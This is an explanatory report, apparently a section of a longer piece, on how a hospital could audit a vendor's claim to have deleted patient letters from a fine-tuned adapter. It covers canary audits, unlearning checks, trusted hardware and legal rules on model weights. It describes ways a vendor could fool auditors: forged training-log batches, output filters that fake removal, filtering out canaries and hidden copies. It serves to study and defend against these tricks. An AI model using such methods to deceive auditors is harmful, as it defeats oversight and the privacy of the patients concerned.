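A successful attack proves retention only if the auditor knows how often it would succeed by accident. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership tests cannot meet this standard for large commercial models. Measuring the rate of accidental success for one record requires retraining the model without that record, which outsiders can't do. Testing the attack on other records is not a substitute, because the model might predict this particular record well even if it never trained on it.

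The hospital is in a better position to check than most outsiders. The vendor's training run takes hours, so an auditor with the letters and the training settings could train several adapters without the disputed letter and count how often the attack still flags it.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a test that needs no retraining. Before handing over the letters, the hospital invents a patient, draws up a list of 10,000 possible record numbers and picks one at random. It writes that number into the invented patient's letter and keeps the list to itself. After training, the auditor computes the adapter's loss on all 10,000 numbers. If the adapter never trained on that letter, the planted number is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss, so the chance of its ranking first is at most 1 in 10,000. In general, for a list of N candidates,

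chance that the planted one ranks among the lowest k by accident ≤ k / N

This holds for any model or training method, as long as the hospital chose at random and nothing else in the training depended on the choice. Zhang and colleagues also accept long word-for-word extraction as proof, since a model would almost never produce such text by chance.

The auditor can repeat the test after the vendor claims to have unlearned the letter. If the planted number still ranks first, the unlearning failed. If it drops to the middle of the list, the adapter no longer favours it, but the vendor may have spotted the invented patient and removed only that patient's record. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which dishonest providers defeated checks that relied on planted records in this way.

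### Audits with many canaries

Made-up records planted for testing are called canaries, and with enough of them an auditor can estimate how much a training procedure leaks. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) sets out a method that trains the model only once:

1. Write a set of canaries and flip a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. After training, give each canary a score, such as how much fine-tuning lowered its loss.
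3. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring were not, and make no guess about the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses and convert the count into a lower bound on ε.

If training is differentially private and δ is 0, an auditor's guess about whether a record was in the training data is correct with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 50% at ε = 0, 73% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4. An auditor who gets 90 out of 100 guesses right can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 84%, and therefore that ε is at least 1.6. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 3.5, so a small audit can't show that ε is large, however badly the adapter leaks.

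The result also depends on the kind of canary. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds at Google in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model with rank-64 LoRA on about 466,000 Enron emails, replacing some emails with 3,000 canaries and holding out another 3,000 for comparison. The canaries were random tokens, real emails, or templates filled with invented personal details.

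The canaries that gave the strongest membership results came from the base model, which was asked to write a plausible email from an energy company with a setting that made it choose unlikely words more often. The resulting text was unusual enough to stand out but close enough to ordinary language for an adapter to learn. Random tokens did worse unless they were repeated 30 times, although a fully fine-tuned smaller model memorized them easily after 10 repetitions. The best canaries for a rank-4 adapter were close to ordinary text, while stranger text worked better at higher ranks, so an auditor has to fit the canaries to the adapter.

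The choice of canaries can change an audit's conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues trained a smaller model with so little added noise that its formal privacy guarantee was practically worthless. They treated leakage as worrying if an attacker could identify 75% of the canaries used in training while wrongly flagging 25% of those left out. Only some of the canaries written by the base model met that threshold, so an auditor using any of the older kinds would have found no cause for concern. Mitchell and colleagues call a low-leakage result necessary for privacy but often not sufficient.

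LoRA seems to make auditing harder. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports canary audits of a small GPT-2 model trained with guarantees of ε = 4 and ε = 8. The audits usually found a bound above 1 for full fine-tuning, but not always for LoRA. Some researchers now select or optimise canaries for audits. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) looks for canaries that strongly affect their own scores and barely affect one another's. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), optimised images gave higher bounds than earlier canaries when the claimed ε was large, but not consistently at ε = 1.

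A vendor can also lower the audited bound by dropping the canaries. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a defence that filtered out about 75% of 500 mislabelled images used as canaries, which sharply reduced the bound. If the vendor's data cleaning removed odd-looking letters before training, an audit could show little leakage even though the adapter retained just as much about ordinary patients.

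Canaries can also help test models trained on a fine-tuned model's output. Mitchell and colleagues had their fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained another model on those, and looked for the original canaries in it. They could still identify canaries and recover some of their text, though much less reliably than from the fine-tuned model. An auditor could test the vendor's September model the same way. But the hospital must plant the canaries before the vendor trains the adapter, so it is too late to start when the deletion statement arrives.

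### Auditing an unlearning method

Sarmasarkar and colleagues extended the canary method to unlearning in July 2026. Their auditor can run the training and unlearning procedures as often as needed, and knows the starting weights and the order in which the data arrive. The only things hidden from the auditor are the random noise that the procedures add and the choice made in step 1 of each run:

1. Set aside some groups of records, pick half of them at random, and train on those along with the rest of the data.
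2. Use the unlearning method to remove the chosen groups.
3. Examine only the resulting model and guess which groups it trained on and unlearned, and which it never saw.

If the method works, the guesses should be no better than chance. For methods without a certificate, the auditor used 50 runs to learn what the two cases look like and 10 more to count correct guesses. It then calculated the smallest ε consistent with that count at 95% confidence. The table shows the results for a small image classifier that had to forget a random tenth of its training images and a small text model that had to forget some of Shakespeare's characters.

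| Unlearning method | Lower bound on ε, images | Lower bound on ε, text |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning (certified) | about 0 | not tested |
| Gradient ascent, then training on retained data | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Training on retained data only | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.18 |

The Hessian-based update resembles the Newton step described earlier, with noise added. Its proof assumes a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks don't have. The worst result for images therefore came from a method with a certificate that did not apply. An auditor needs to check a certificate's assumptions as well as its ε.

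The figures near zero are harder to interpret. Noisy fine-tuning stayed near zero even with a target of ε = 100,000, which guarantees nothing. Either the method removes far more than its proof guarantees, or the auditor was too weak to detect what remained. In simpler problems with convex losses, the measured bound came closer to the guarantee. Gradient ascent scored 0.17 on the text and 79.5 on the images, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

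The method tests a procedure and never examines the adapter the vendor ships. The vendor could manage 60 training runs of a few hours each, but the auditor would need the letters to do them. The result would apply to the shipped adapter only if the vendor had used the same procedure with the same settings.

### Different data can produce the same weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no examination of a model's weights can settle whether it has unlearned something, because different training data can lead to the same weights. If they are right, an auditor cannot verify that an adapter has forgotten its source data by examining the finished adapter alone.

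Thudi and colleagues base their argument on how a gradient step works. Each step averages the pushes from a small batch of records. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch contains one letter that pushes it up by 3 and another that pushes it down by 1. The average push is 1 upward. Two other letters, pushing up by 0.5 and 1.5, give the same average, so an auditor can't tell from the resulting weight which pair the vendor used. A real batch would have to match across 40 million weights, which is much harder, but they found close matches for standard models by sampling many alternative batches and keeping the best.

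This undermines one natural form of evidence, a training log that lists every checkpoint and the batch that led from each to the next. A verifier can repeat the steps and accept the log if every result is close to the recorded checkpoint. The verifier has to allow small differences because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A dishonest vendor could keep its old log, find each batch that contains one of the 500 letters, and replace it with a batch that contains none of them but has nearly the same effect. The log would then show a run that never used the letters, even though the adapter was trained on them and has not changed. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a vendor could use the same method to answer a successful membership test, by producing a log in which the record never appears.

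Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure and can't be verified by inspecting the resulting model. An auditor can only check a vendor's claim that it ran a particular algorithm, and only if the vendor ran it in a way that outsiders can verify. They apply this to certified unlearning too, since a proof about one algorithm doesn't help if the vendor ran another.

Researchers disagree about how easily a vendor could exploit this. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that the errors introduced by forged batches were often several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary differences between runs on different hardware, so a verifier who set a tight tolerance would catch them. They conjecture that finding an exact substitute made of valid data may be computationally infeasible even for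 simple models. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit (2025) proves under certain assumptions that a randomly drawn record is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute. Forged logs are therefore a weaker threat than the original argument suggests, as long as someone recomputes the steps. That person needs every batch, and after the deletion only the hospital can supply the letters.

The argument also does little to weaken positive evidence of retention. Another dataset could in principle have produced an adapter that ranks the hospital's planted number first out of 10,000, but the probability of that happening by accident is known and small.

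### Tests that a vendor can deceive

An auditor who sees only the tool's outputs depends on the vendor to supply honest ones. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed how easily a provider can fake them, using two deceptions on image classifiers. To fake the removal of a whole category, they retrained only the classifier's last layer, so that it gave confused answers about that category while the earlier layers kept everything they had learned. To fake the removal of individual records, they left the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it that recognised those records and returned the answers the model gives for similar records it had never seen.

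The fake removals passed 97.0% of the time for categories and 97.7% for individual records, across three kinds of output check based on accuracy, membership inference and changes in the model's predictions. The vendor could fake a removal in a similar way by putting a filter that detects the 500 patients' letters in front of the drafting tool.

Zhou and colleagues propose looking inside the model instead. Their auditor runs the original and the unlearned model in a controlled environment that exposes the activations, but not the weights. For each record that the provider should have removed, the auditor measures four changes between the two models:

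- which units respond most strongly to the record
- how far its list of activations has turned in direction
- which other records have the most similar activations
- how typical the record looks among others of its category

The auditor makes the same measurements on retained records, so that general drift in the model does not count as unlearning. The vendor passes if at least two of the four changes are larger than random relabelling of the records would produce.

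This check judged 98.9% of category removals and 94.9% of individual removals correctly, and rejected more than 99% of the fakes. It was less reliable on partial removals. When the researchers removed only three-quarters of the requested records, the check still accepted the result 65% of the time for individual records and 84% of the time for categories. At those rates, the vendor could leave 125 of the 500 letters in place and still have a good chance of passing.

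The auditor also needs the original model and the records that the vendor should have deleted, so both must be kept until the audit is over. Zhou and colleagues assume that the environment reports the activations honestly and that the model under test is the one submitted. They have not yet tested the method on language models. A change in the activations is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems, since the relearning experiments described earlier recovered information from models whose activations had changed.

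*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these checks, points out that a provider can deceive an auditor more simply by reporting only the checks its model passed, since a model can pass one check and fail another.

### Evidence of deletion can reveal who was in the data

A vendor that wants to give each patient evidence of removal faces a further problem. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose measuring the evidence as a gap between two models:

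gap = average over the record's tokens of [ln(probability under the original model) − ln(probability under the unlearned model)]

If the gap is large for the removed records and near zero for the retained ones, the provider can show that something happened to the removed records in particular. But anyone who sees a large gap can infer that the record was in the training data and that its owner asked for its removal. If a patient had asked for removal to hide a stay on a psychiatric ward, this evidence would expose the stay.

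Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods, and none did well on all four of forgetting, retained ability, evidence of deletion and resistance to membership attacks. They then designed a two-stage remedy. The first stage trains the unlearned model further until the average gap on the removed records reaches 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely than before. This produced clear evidence of deletion but also made the removed records easier for outsiders to spot. After gradient ascent, for example, the distance between an attacker's AUC and that of random guessing grew from 0.10 to 0.30.

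The second stage hides the gap from users. The original model drafts each answer, and the software compares the draft's probabilities under the two models. If the gap is too large, the software rejects the draft and has the original model write another with the rejected draft's words blocked. The attacker's advantage then fell to between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven methods. On a benchmark of news articles, the system also lost about a third of its performance on material it was supposed to keep.

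This system is a problem for a deletion claim because the original model still writes every answer. A vendor that adopted it would have to keep the adapter it trained on all 5,000 letters and run it every day. The evidence would show that a second model exists that treats the 500 letters differently. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights could in theory use the difference between the two models to extract the very data people had asked to have deleted.

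The conflict is milder if only the hospital sees the evidence, because the hospital already knows whose letters it sent. It would still have to trust the vendor's calculation of the gap or get access to both models.

### Logs, trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

If unlearning is a property of the procedure, the auditor needs evidence about the procedure. Much of that evidence relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from files. Changing even one character of a file gives a different hash. Suppose the hospital prepares the file of 4,500 retained letters itself and notes its hash. If a trustworthy record shows that the vendor trained the new adapter on a file with that hash, the file did not contain the 500 letters. The record must also show that the run started from new values of A and B.

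A signed training log is the simplest such record. The signature shows who vouched for the log and that nobody has altered it since, but someone still has to recompute the training steps to check that the log is true.

Trusted hardware can replace much of that recomputation. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs a program without letting the rest of the machine read or change it. In *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, Duddu describes a system in which the protected area hashes the training data, settings and resulting model, and the hardware signs the hashes together. The hospital could check the signature without seeing the vendor's code or weights. A similar signature can tie each output to a particular model file, so the vendor couldn't show the auditor one adapter and run another.

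Duddu reports an overhead below 5% for most of these signatures. Signing individual outputs initially added between 39% and 3,955%, but reusing one certified signing key cut this to about 1% or less. The hospital would have to trust the chip manufacturer and assume nobody has leaked the signing keys.

Zero-knowledge proofs let the vendor prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, and the auditor doesn't have to trust a hardware manufacturer. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies them to unlearning and adds defences against two known ways of forging batches. According to Duddu, who works on the hardware alternative, such proofs are still too slow for practical use and require changes to standard model operations.

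| Evidence | Which data produced the adapter | Which files the vendor erased |
|---|---|---|
| Signed training log | An account that someone with the letters can check by repeating the steps | That someone recorded a deletion |
| Trusted hardware | That this file of letters and these settings produced this adapter, if the chip and its keys are sound | That a deletion program ran, but not what a disk outside the protected area kept |
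| Zero-knowledge proof | That the adapter follows from data with this hash by the stated calculation | Nothing, since the proof concerns a calculation and not the contents of a disk |

### Why no evidence can rule out another copy

A vendor can retrain on the 4,500 letters in trusted hardware, delete the old adapter and hand over every log and signature, but still have a copy of the old adapter that it made beforehand. Copying a file doesn't alter it, so this vendor's new adapter, logs, signatures and proofs can be identical to those of a vendor that kept no copy. Any test the auditor applies to that evidence would then give the same result for both vendors.

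The hospital can make copying harder if it plans ahead. It could send the letters encrypted and release the key only to a protected area running a program that the hospital has inspected. If that program writes out only the adapter, no readable letter reaches the vendor's ordinary disks. To control the adapter as well, the program would have to encrypt it before writing it out, keep the adapter's key inside the protected area, and run the drafting tool there. Erasing that key would then make every copy of the adapter useless. This protection depends on the program having no flaws and the hardware never leaking a key, and the vendor can't add it once the adapter has been trained in the ordinary way.

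Without such a design, the auditor has to search the vendor's storage. A hash search finds exact copies of the old adapter but misses the merged and quantised versions because their files differ. The planted record number is more useful here, because the auditor can load any model file that turns up and check where the number ranks. A high rank would identify a model derived from the old adapter, whatever its file name. But the auditor can test only the files the search finds, and the search may miss the spare drive.

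## What do laws, contracts and data-use agreements say about the trained weights?

The vendor can't prove that it has erased every copy of its adapter, and the laws and contracts that bind the vendor may not require it to erase any. Most of these rules predate fine-tuned language models, so regulators and courts have had to decide whether words such as "data" and "copy" cover a file of weights. A few rules treat weights as data regardless of what the weights retain. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models because of how the companies obtained or used the training data. European data protection authorities and copyright courts mostly consider whether anyone can recover the original information from the weights. Deletion clauses in contracts usually mention only the data.

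### Rules that treat weights as data

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, has the clearest rule. Researchers who want access to its controlled databases of genetic and related information about research participants must sign an agreement with a section on destroying the data when their project ends. Since March 2025, under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a generative AI model developed with this data and the model's parameters each count as a "Data Derivative". Researchers may share the model only with collaborators NIH has also approved. They may not keep it after the project closes, but they can apply to renew the project and continue using it.

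The rule has no exception for models that pass a leakage test. A researcher who trained an adapter with strict differential privacy would have to give it up on the same day as one who trained an adapter for hundreds of passes over the data and never tested it for leakage.

NIH explained its reasons two months later in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). It was concerned that models may memorize and leak the underlying data, and it described the ban on sharing and keeping the models as a temporary pause. It asked researchers and companies which techniques could reduce the risks, including membership inference, and took comments until July 2025. The rule is therefore a precaution while NIH works out a policy, and NIH has not found that every such model contains participants' data.

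NIH has not issued that policy. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed common access rules for many kinds of human data, including personal health data, but the proposal does not mention AI models or their parameters. The closest it comes is a question about imputation servers, which fill gaps in one person's genetic data by comparing it with a panel built from other people's. NIH is considering whether to let researchers run their own, provided that they protect the data behind the panel from disclosure and attacks. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list of pending rules, listed the proposal as still under consideration in November 2026. The March 2025 rule is written to last until NIH issues guidance on generative AI models.

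The maintainers of MIMIC, the hospital database mentioned earlier, also tell researchers in their guidelines to treat any derived model as containing sensitive information, but they don't require researchers to destroy it. Anyone who wants to share such a model should do so through PhysioNet, the website that distributes MIMIC, under the same agreement as the source data.

PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) prohibits researchers from giving third parties access to the data and does not allow outside language-model services to store it. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models locally. It warns that a service promising "zero data retention" may still retain data through logging or caching, and that it can't verify what such services do. A researcher who uploaded MIMIC records to a commercial fine-tuning service would break these terms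 regardless of what the adapter retained.

Presuming that weights contain data avoids the main difficulty of the previous section, that a failed attack doesn't show an adapter has lost any of the data. But it also means that some harmless models will be deleted or restricted. Nor does it prevent hidden copies, because NIH, like the hospital, would have to trust a researcher who reports deleting the weights.

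### Orders to destroy models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further and ordered companies to delete models along with data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement or model deletion. These are some of the orders and settlements:

| Company and year | Data at issue | What else the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook profiles collected through a personality quiz | algorithms and equations that came wholly or partly from the data |
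| Everalbum, 2021 | photos that users had stored in its app | face-recognition models and algorithms developed with the photos |
| WW International, 2022 | children's details, collected without parents' permission | algorithms derived from the details |
| Ring, 2023 | customers' home videos that the company had no right to review | models and algorithms derived from the videos |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | images of shoppers from a face-recognition system | algorithms and other products developed with the images |
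| Avast, 2024 | customers' web-browsing records, sold through a subsidiary | products and algorithms that the subsidiary derived from the records |

None of these orders depended on evidence that the model had memorized anything. The FTC reasoned that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had obtained or used improperly. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to delete the images and anything they had built from them. An order like that would reach the contractor and the second hospital to which the vendor sent its adapter.

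The vendor is in a different position if the hospital gave it permission to train on the letters. But in the Everalbum case, the FTC also accused the company of promising to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts and then keeping them. A false promise of deletion can therefore lead to FTC action even if the company collected the data lawfully.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that the penalty can be grossly disproportionate, because a company has to destroy the whole model however little the tainted data contributed to it. If the vendor had obtained one of its 5,000 letters improperly, an order worded like the one against Cambridge Analytica would cover the entire adapter. Everalbum had combined faces from users' photos with public datasets, so its models were trained partly on data that nobody objected to.

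Supporters of the remedy can reply that without it, a company could train on whatever it liked, delete the files when caught and keep the product. Wilf-Townsend's objection is strongest for a base model, because removing one source could mean repeating months of pretraining at enormous cost. It is much weaker for an adapter, because the vendor could destroy the adapter and train another on the remaining 4,999 letters in a few hours, if the hospital still had them.

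### Data protection law and what someone can recover

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts keeping an adapter only if the adapter contains personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to a person who can be identified.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed the question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The authorities should decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

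1. that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

The Board requires the likelihood to be "insignificant", taking into account every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. For the vendor, those means include running the adapter with the public base model and reading every token probability. The Board lists membership inference and the reproduction of training text among the attacks that a test should cover. The developer also has to document its case, so a vendor that never tested its adapter would have little evidence to show an authority.

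LoRA adapters have completed telephone numbers from the Enron emails, which suggests that an ordinary adapter could fail this test. If a drafting tool reproduced an old letter while a doctor was writing a new one, that would be an accidental disclosure.

If the adapter isn't anonymous, storing it counts as processing personal data, and patients' rights apply to it, including the right to erasure. The Board also said that when a company has trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that is proportionate. This is close to the FTC's remedy, but the proportionality condition addresses Wilf-Townsend's concern. The opinion guides the national authorities but does not bind the courts.

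Five months before the Board's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view, arguing in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and records relationships among them as weights, and that no token or weight refers to a particular person. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and nobody can demand that a developer erase their data from the model. People can still exercise their rights over what they type into a system and what comes out of it. The authority also said that training must be lawful, but that a violation during training doesn't make it unlawful to use the model later.

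Hamburg is right that nobody could point to one patient's part of the adapter file, but information spread across many weights can still be recoverable. Segal and colleagues' heavily trained adapters linked names to identity numbers, and a general claim about how language models work can't rule out something similar in a particular adapter.

California's privacy law gives consumers the right to have companies delete personal information collected from them. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems capable of outputting it. A company can therefore no longer argue that information stops being personal because it is now in a model. The law doesn't specify how much prompting a system can require and still count as "capable".

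The California law probably wouldn't help the hospital's patients, because it exempts medical information that state or federal health privacy rules already cover. It matters more for a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' correspondence.

### Copyright courts and memorized text

Courts in copyright cases have had to decide whether a model contains a copy of a particular work. Copyright doesn't protect a diagnosis or a telephone number, so these cases would not help a patient directly, but they contain the most detailed legal reasoning so far on when text is "in" a set of weights.

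GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models' parameters, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The judges considered the details of how memorization works irrelevant. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* attributes the result mainly to how easily simple prompts produced the lyrics.

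The Regional Court Munich I ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a model but still put the duty on the developer. The firm suggests output filters, licences, and retraining for future versions. A filter would keep users from seeing the lyrics but leave them in the weights, where the court had found a separate infringement.

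OpenAI's appeal is pending at Munich's higher regional court. Preiss and Hersey (2025) expected it to focus on whether memorization counts as reproduction (*OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*).

The same Munich chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the AI music company Suno. According to Conventus Law, it ruled that a model has memorized a work if its parameters retain at least part of the work's content, rather than only general patterns. An exact copy isn't necessary. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards detail, and to a kind of JPEG image in which the information is scattered through the file. Suno had objected that a copy must be in a stable place from which someone can retrieve it. The court found that full access to the parameters met that condition.

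Suno also argued that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA had claimed only that they held six songs. The same argument would be even weaker for a vendor's adapter, since the earlier estimates suggest that a rank-16 adapter has room for all 5,000 letters.

The court's reasoning about memorization resembles the tests described earlier. GEMA had entered a song's lyrics, title and style but nothing about its melody, and the model produced the original melody. Because the same lyrics could be set to any number of melodies, the judges concluded that this one had come from the model. The hospital could make a similar argument if the adapter produced a patient's record number when given the patient's name and admission dates.

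The hospital would have to rule out chance more carefully than GEMA did. GEMA repeated some prompts up to 176 times before it got a match, and the court accepted one matching output per song. That is reasonable for a melody, which is very unlikely to recur by accident. But if the secret were a two-digit code with 100 possible values, 176 random guesses would include the right one 83% of the time. For short secrets, the hospital would need the planted list of record numbers described in the previous section, or a comparison with the base model.

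The Suno judgment is not final either, and the court did not decide whether the weights would also count as copies under US law.

### The London case and the appeals

In November 2025, the High Court in London reached a different result. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the question was whether importing the model into the UK and distributing it there infringed Getty's copyright. Getty argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" because producing them in the UK would have broken the law. The court found that the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs.

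The judge in Getty's case against Stability AI accepted that an "infringing copy" can be an intangible electronic file. But the file must contain a reproduction, and it isn't enough that Stability AI copied the photographs while producing the model, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. By this reasoning, training on the letters would not by itself make the vendor's adapter a copy of them, so someone would have to show that the adapter contains the letters.

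The Munich and London courts disagree less than their results suggest. The Munich judges had seen the model reproduce the lyrics, while the London judge found on the evidence that the model stored no copies. The cases also involved different laws and kinds of model. A court that followed the London reasoning could still find a copy in an adapter that reproduced a letter from its training data.

The London decision is also under appeal. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. In November 2026, Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal hearing was due that week.

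The EU's highest court has its first generative AI case, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google, but may not settle how EU law treats trained weights. Maciej Szpunar, the court's adviser in the case, recommended in November 2026 that it refuse to answer the two questions about training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). One reason was the lack of evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. Szpunar discusses the trained model anyway in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

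Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that US courts will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits the article discusses.

A test based on extraction shares a practical weakness with the European Data Protection Board's test. The legal status of an unchanged file could change when attacks improve, as they did within three months against the WikiText adapter. A vendor might lawfully conclude in January that its adapter contained no personal data and have to reconsider in April.

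### Contracts that cover only the data

The vendor's contract with the hospital is the most likely source of rules on deletion. In the EU, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between an organisation and any company that processes personal data for it. When the service ends, the company must delete or return all the personal data, as the organisation chooses, and delete existing copies unless the law requires it to keep them.

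This clearly covers the letters, the tokenised versions and the backups. It covers the adapter only if the adapter contains personal data, so the disagreement between Hamburg and the Board applies here too. On Hamburg's view, the vendor could delete the letters, keep the adapter and comply fully. On the Board's view, the vendor would have to show that the adapter was anonymous before keeping it.

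Article 28 also requires the vendor to use the letters only on the hospital's documented instructions. If the vendor decides for itself why and how to use the data, the law treats it as a controller, with a controller's full responsibilities. A vendor that trained an adapter for one hospital's letters and then sold it to others might count as a controller even if it had deleted every letter.

US health privacy rules under HIPAA require a similar contract. When the contract ends, the vendor must, if feasible, return or destroy all protected health information it still maintains "in any form" and keep no copies. Otherwise, the contract's protections continue, and the vendor may use the information only for the purposes that make destruction infeasible.

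The phrase "in any form" helps a hospital that wants the adapter destroyed, because it makes the file format irrelevant. But the clause covers only protected health information, which must identify a patient or provide a reasonable basis to believe it could be used to identify one. The regulation doesn't mention model weights. If tests showed that the adapter could reproduce patients' details, the vendor would struggle to claim that destroying it was infeasible, since deleting the file takes seconds. The commercial loss of a useful product seems a poor fit for that exception. If tests found no such details, each side could read the clause in its own favour.

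An agreement to destroy data does not necessarily cover models. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors who had sued it for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the downloaded files and the copies made from them, subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence. The settlement does not require Anthropic to destroy any model.

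The destruction terms dealt with the library because the judge had ruled that training on books was fair use under US copyright law, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Someone who read only that Anthropic had destroyed the pirated books could easily misjudge what the company still had. Conventus Law reports that the Munich court in the Suno case distinguished the US ruling because the books had never reappeared in the model's outputs.

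A hospital that wants its contract to cover the adapter can avoid these arguments by naming it explicitly, as NIH did with model parameters. The clause would also have to include checkpoints, merged and quantised files, and models trained on the adapter's outputs. It has to be in place before training starts, because afterwards the vendor may have no duty to destroy the adapter on request.

### Deleting the source and excluding it from future training

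When someone asks for erasure, many companies delete that person's source data everywhere it is stored and exclude the person from all future training and fine-tuning, but they do not retrain models that have already learned from the data. Divija Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, made the case for this practice in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* (June 2026).

Kota argues that a company can guarantee exclusion and let an auditor check it, while machine unlearning is not yet reliable enough for legal compliance. The experiments described earlier support her claim about unlearning. She also argues that one person's influence on a model with billions of parameters is already so diluted that retraining would hardly improve that person's privacy.

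She attaches three conditions:

- the original training was lawful
- the request comes from a single person
- evaluation already shows that the model is not memorizing or leaking data

If any of them fails, the company should reconsider retraining at its next planned update. Kota acknowledges that no regulator has tested the position in enforcement, and says it won't hold up under pressure unless the privacy, legal, engineering and product teams all agree on it.

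The argument depends mostly on the third condition. If the model retains nothing about the person, deleting the source is enough, but otherwise the company has complied with only part of the request. The company therefore has to rely on an evaluation of what the model retains, and finding no leakage is weak evidence that there is none. For example, an evaluation that left out appointment details would have missed most of the leakage from Ronaghi and colleagues' model.

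Dilution also doesn't reliably indicate how much a model retains about one person. In the earlier capacity experiments, an adapter stored most of an eight-digit identifier that appeared only four times in the training set.

The case against retraining is weaker for an adapter than for the large models Kota seems to have in mind. Repeating the pretraining of a base model for one person would be absurd, but the vendor could train a new adapter from the base model each month, leaving out the letters of anyone who had objected. That schedule would roughly fit the GDPR, which generally gives organisations a month to tell people what they have done about a request. The hospital would have to lend the vendor the remaining letters each time.

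Leaving a patient's data out of future training runs does not remove what the old adapter retained if those runs continue from that adapter, as the vendor's June run did. Kota's practice gives the patient the full benefit of exclusion only if the next version starts from the base model.

Her second condition also means that the vendor can't rely on this position when the whole contract ends. The hospital is then withdrawing 5,000 patients' letters rather than one patient's, and there will be no later training run on its letters to exclude them from. Whether the vendor may keep the adapter then depends on the contract and on whether patients' information can be recovered from the weights.

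Kota's two steps can also conflict with her evaluation condition. To check whether the adapter has memorized a particular patient's information, the vendor needs that patient's letters, which the first step deletes. The vendor would have to run the tests before deleting the letters, or ask the hospital to run them with its own originals.

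## What would a truthful data-destruction attestation say?

The hospital learns what the vendor has done mainly from the statement the vendor signs. Most such statements follow forms companies use when disposing of old computers. Those forms describe storage devices and have no field for a trained model.

### What existing certificates cover

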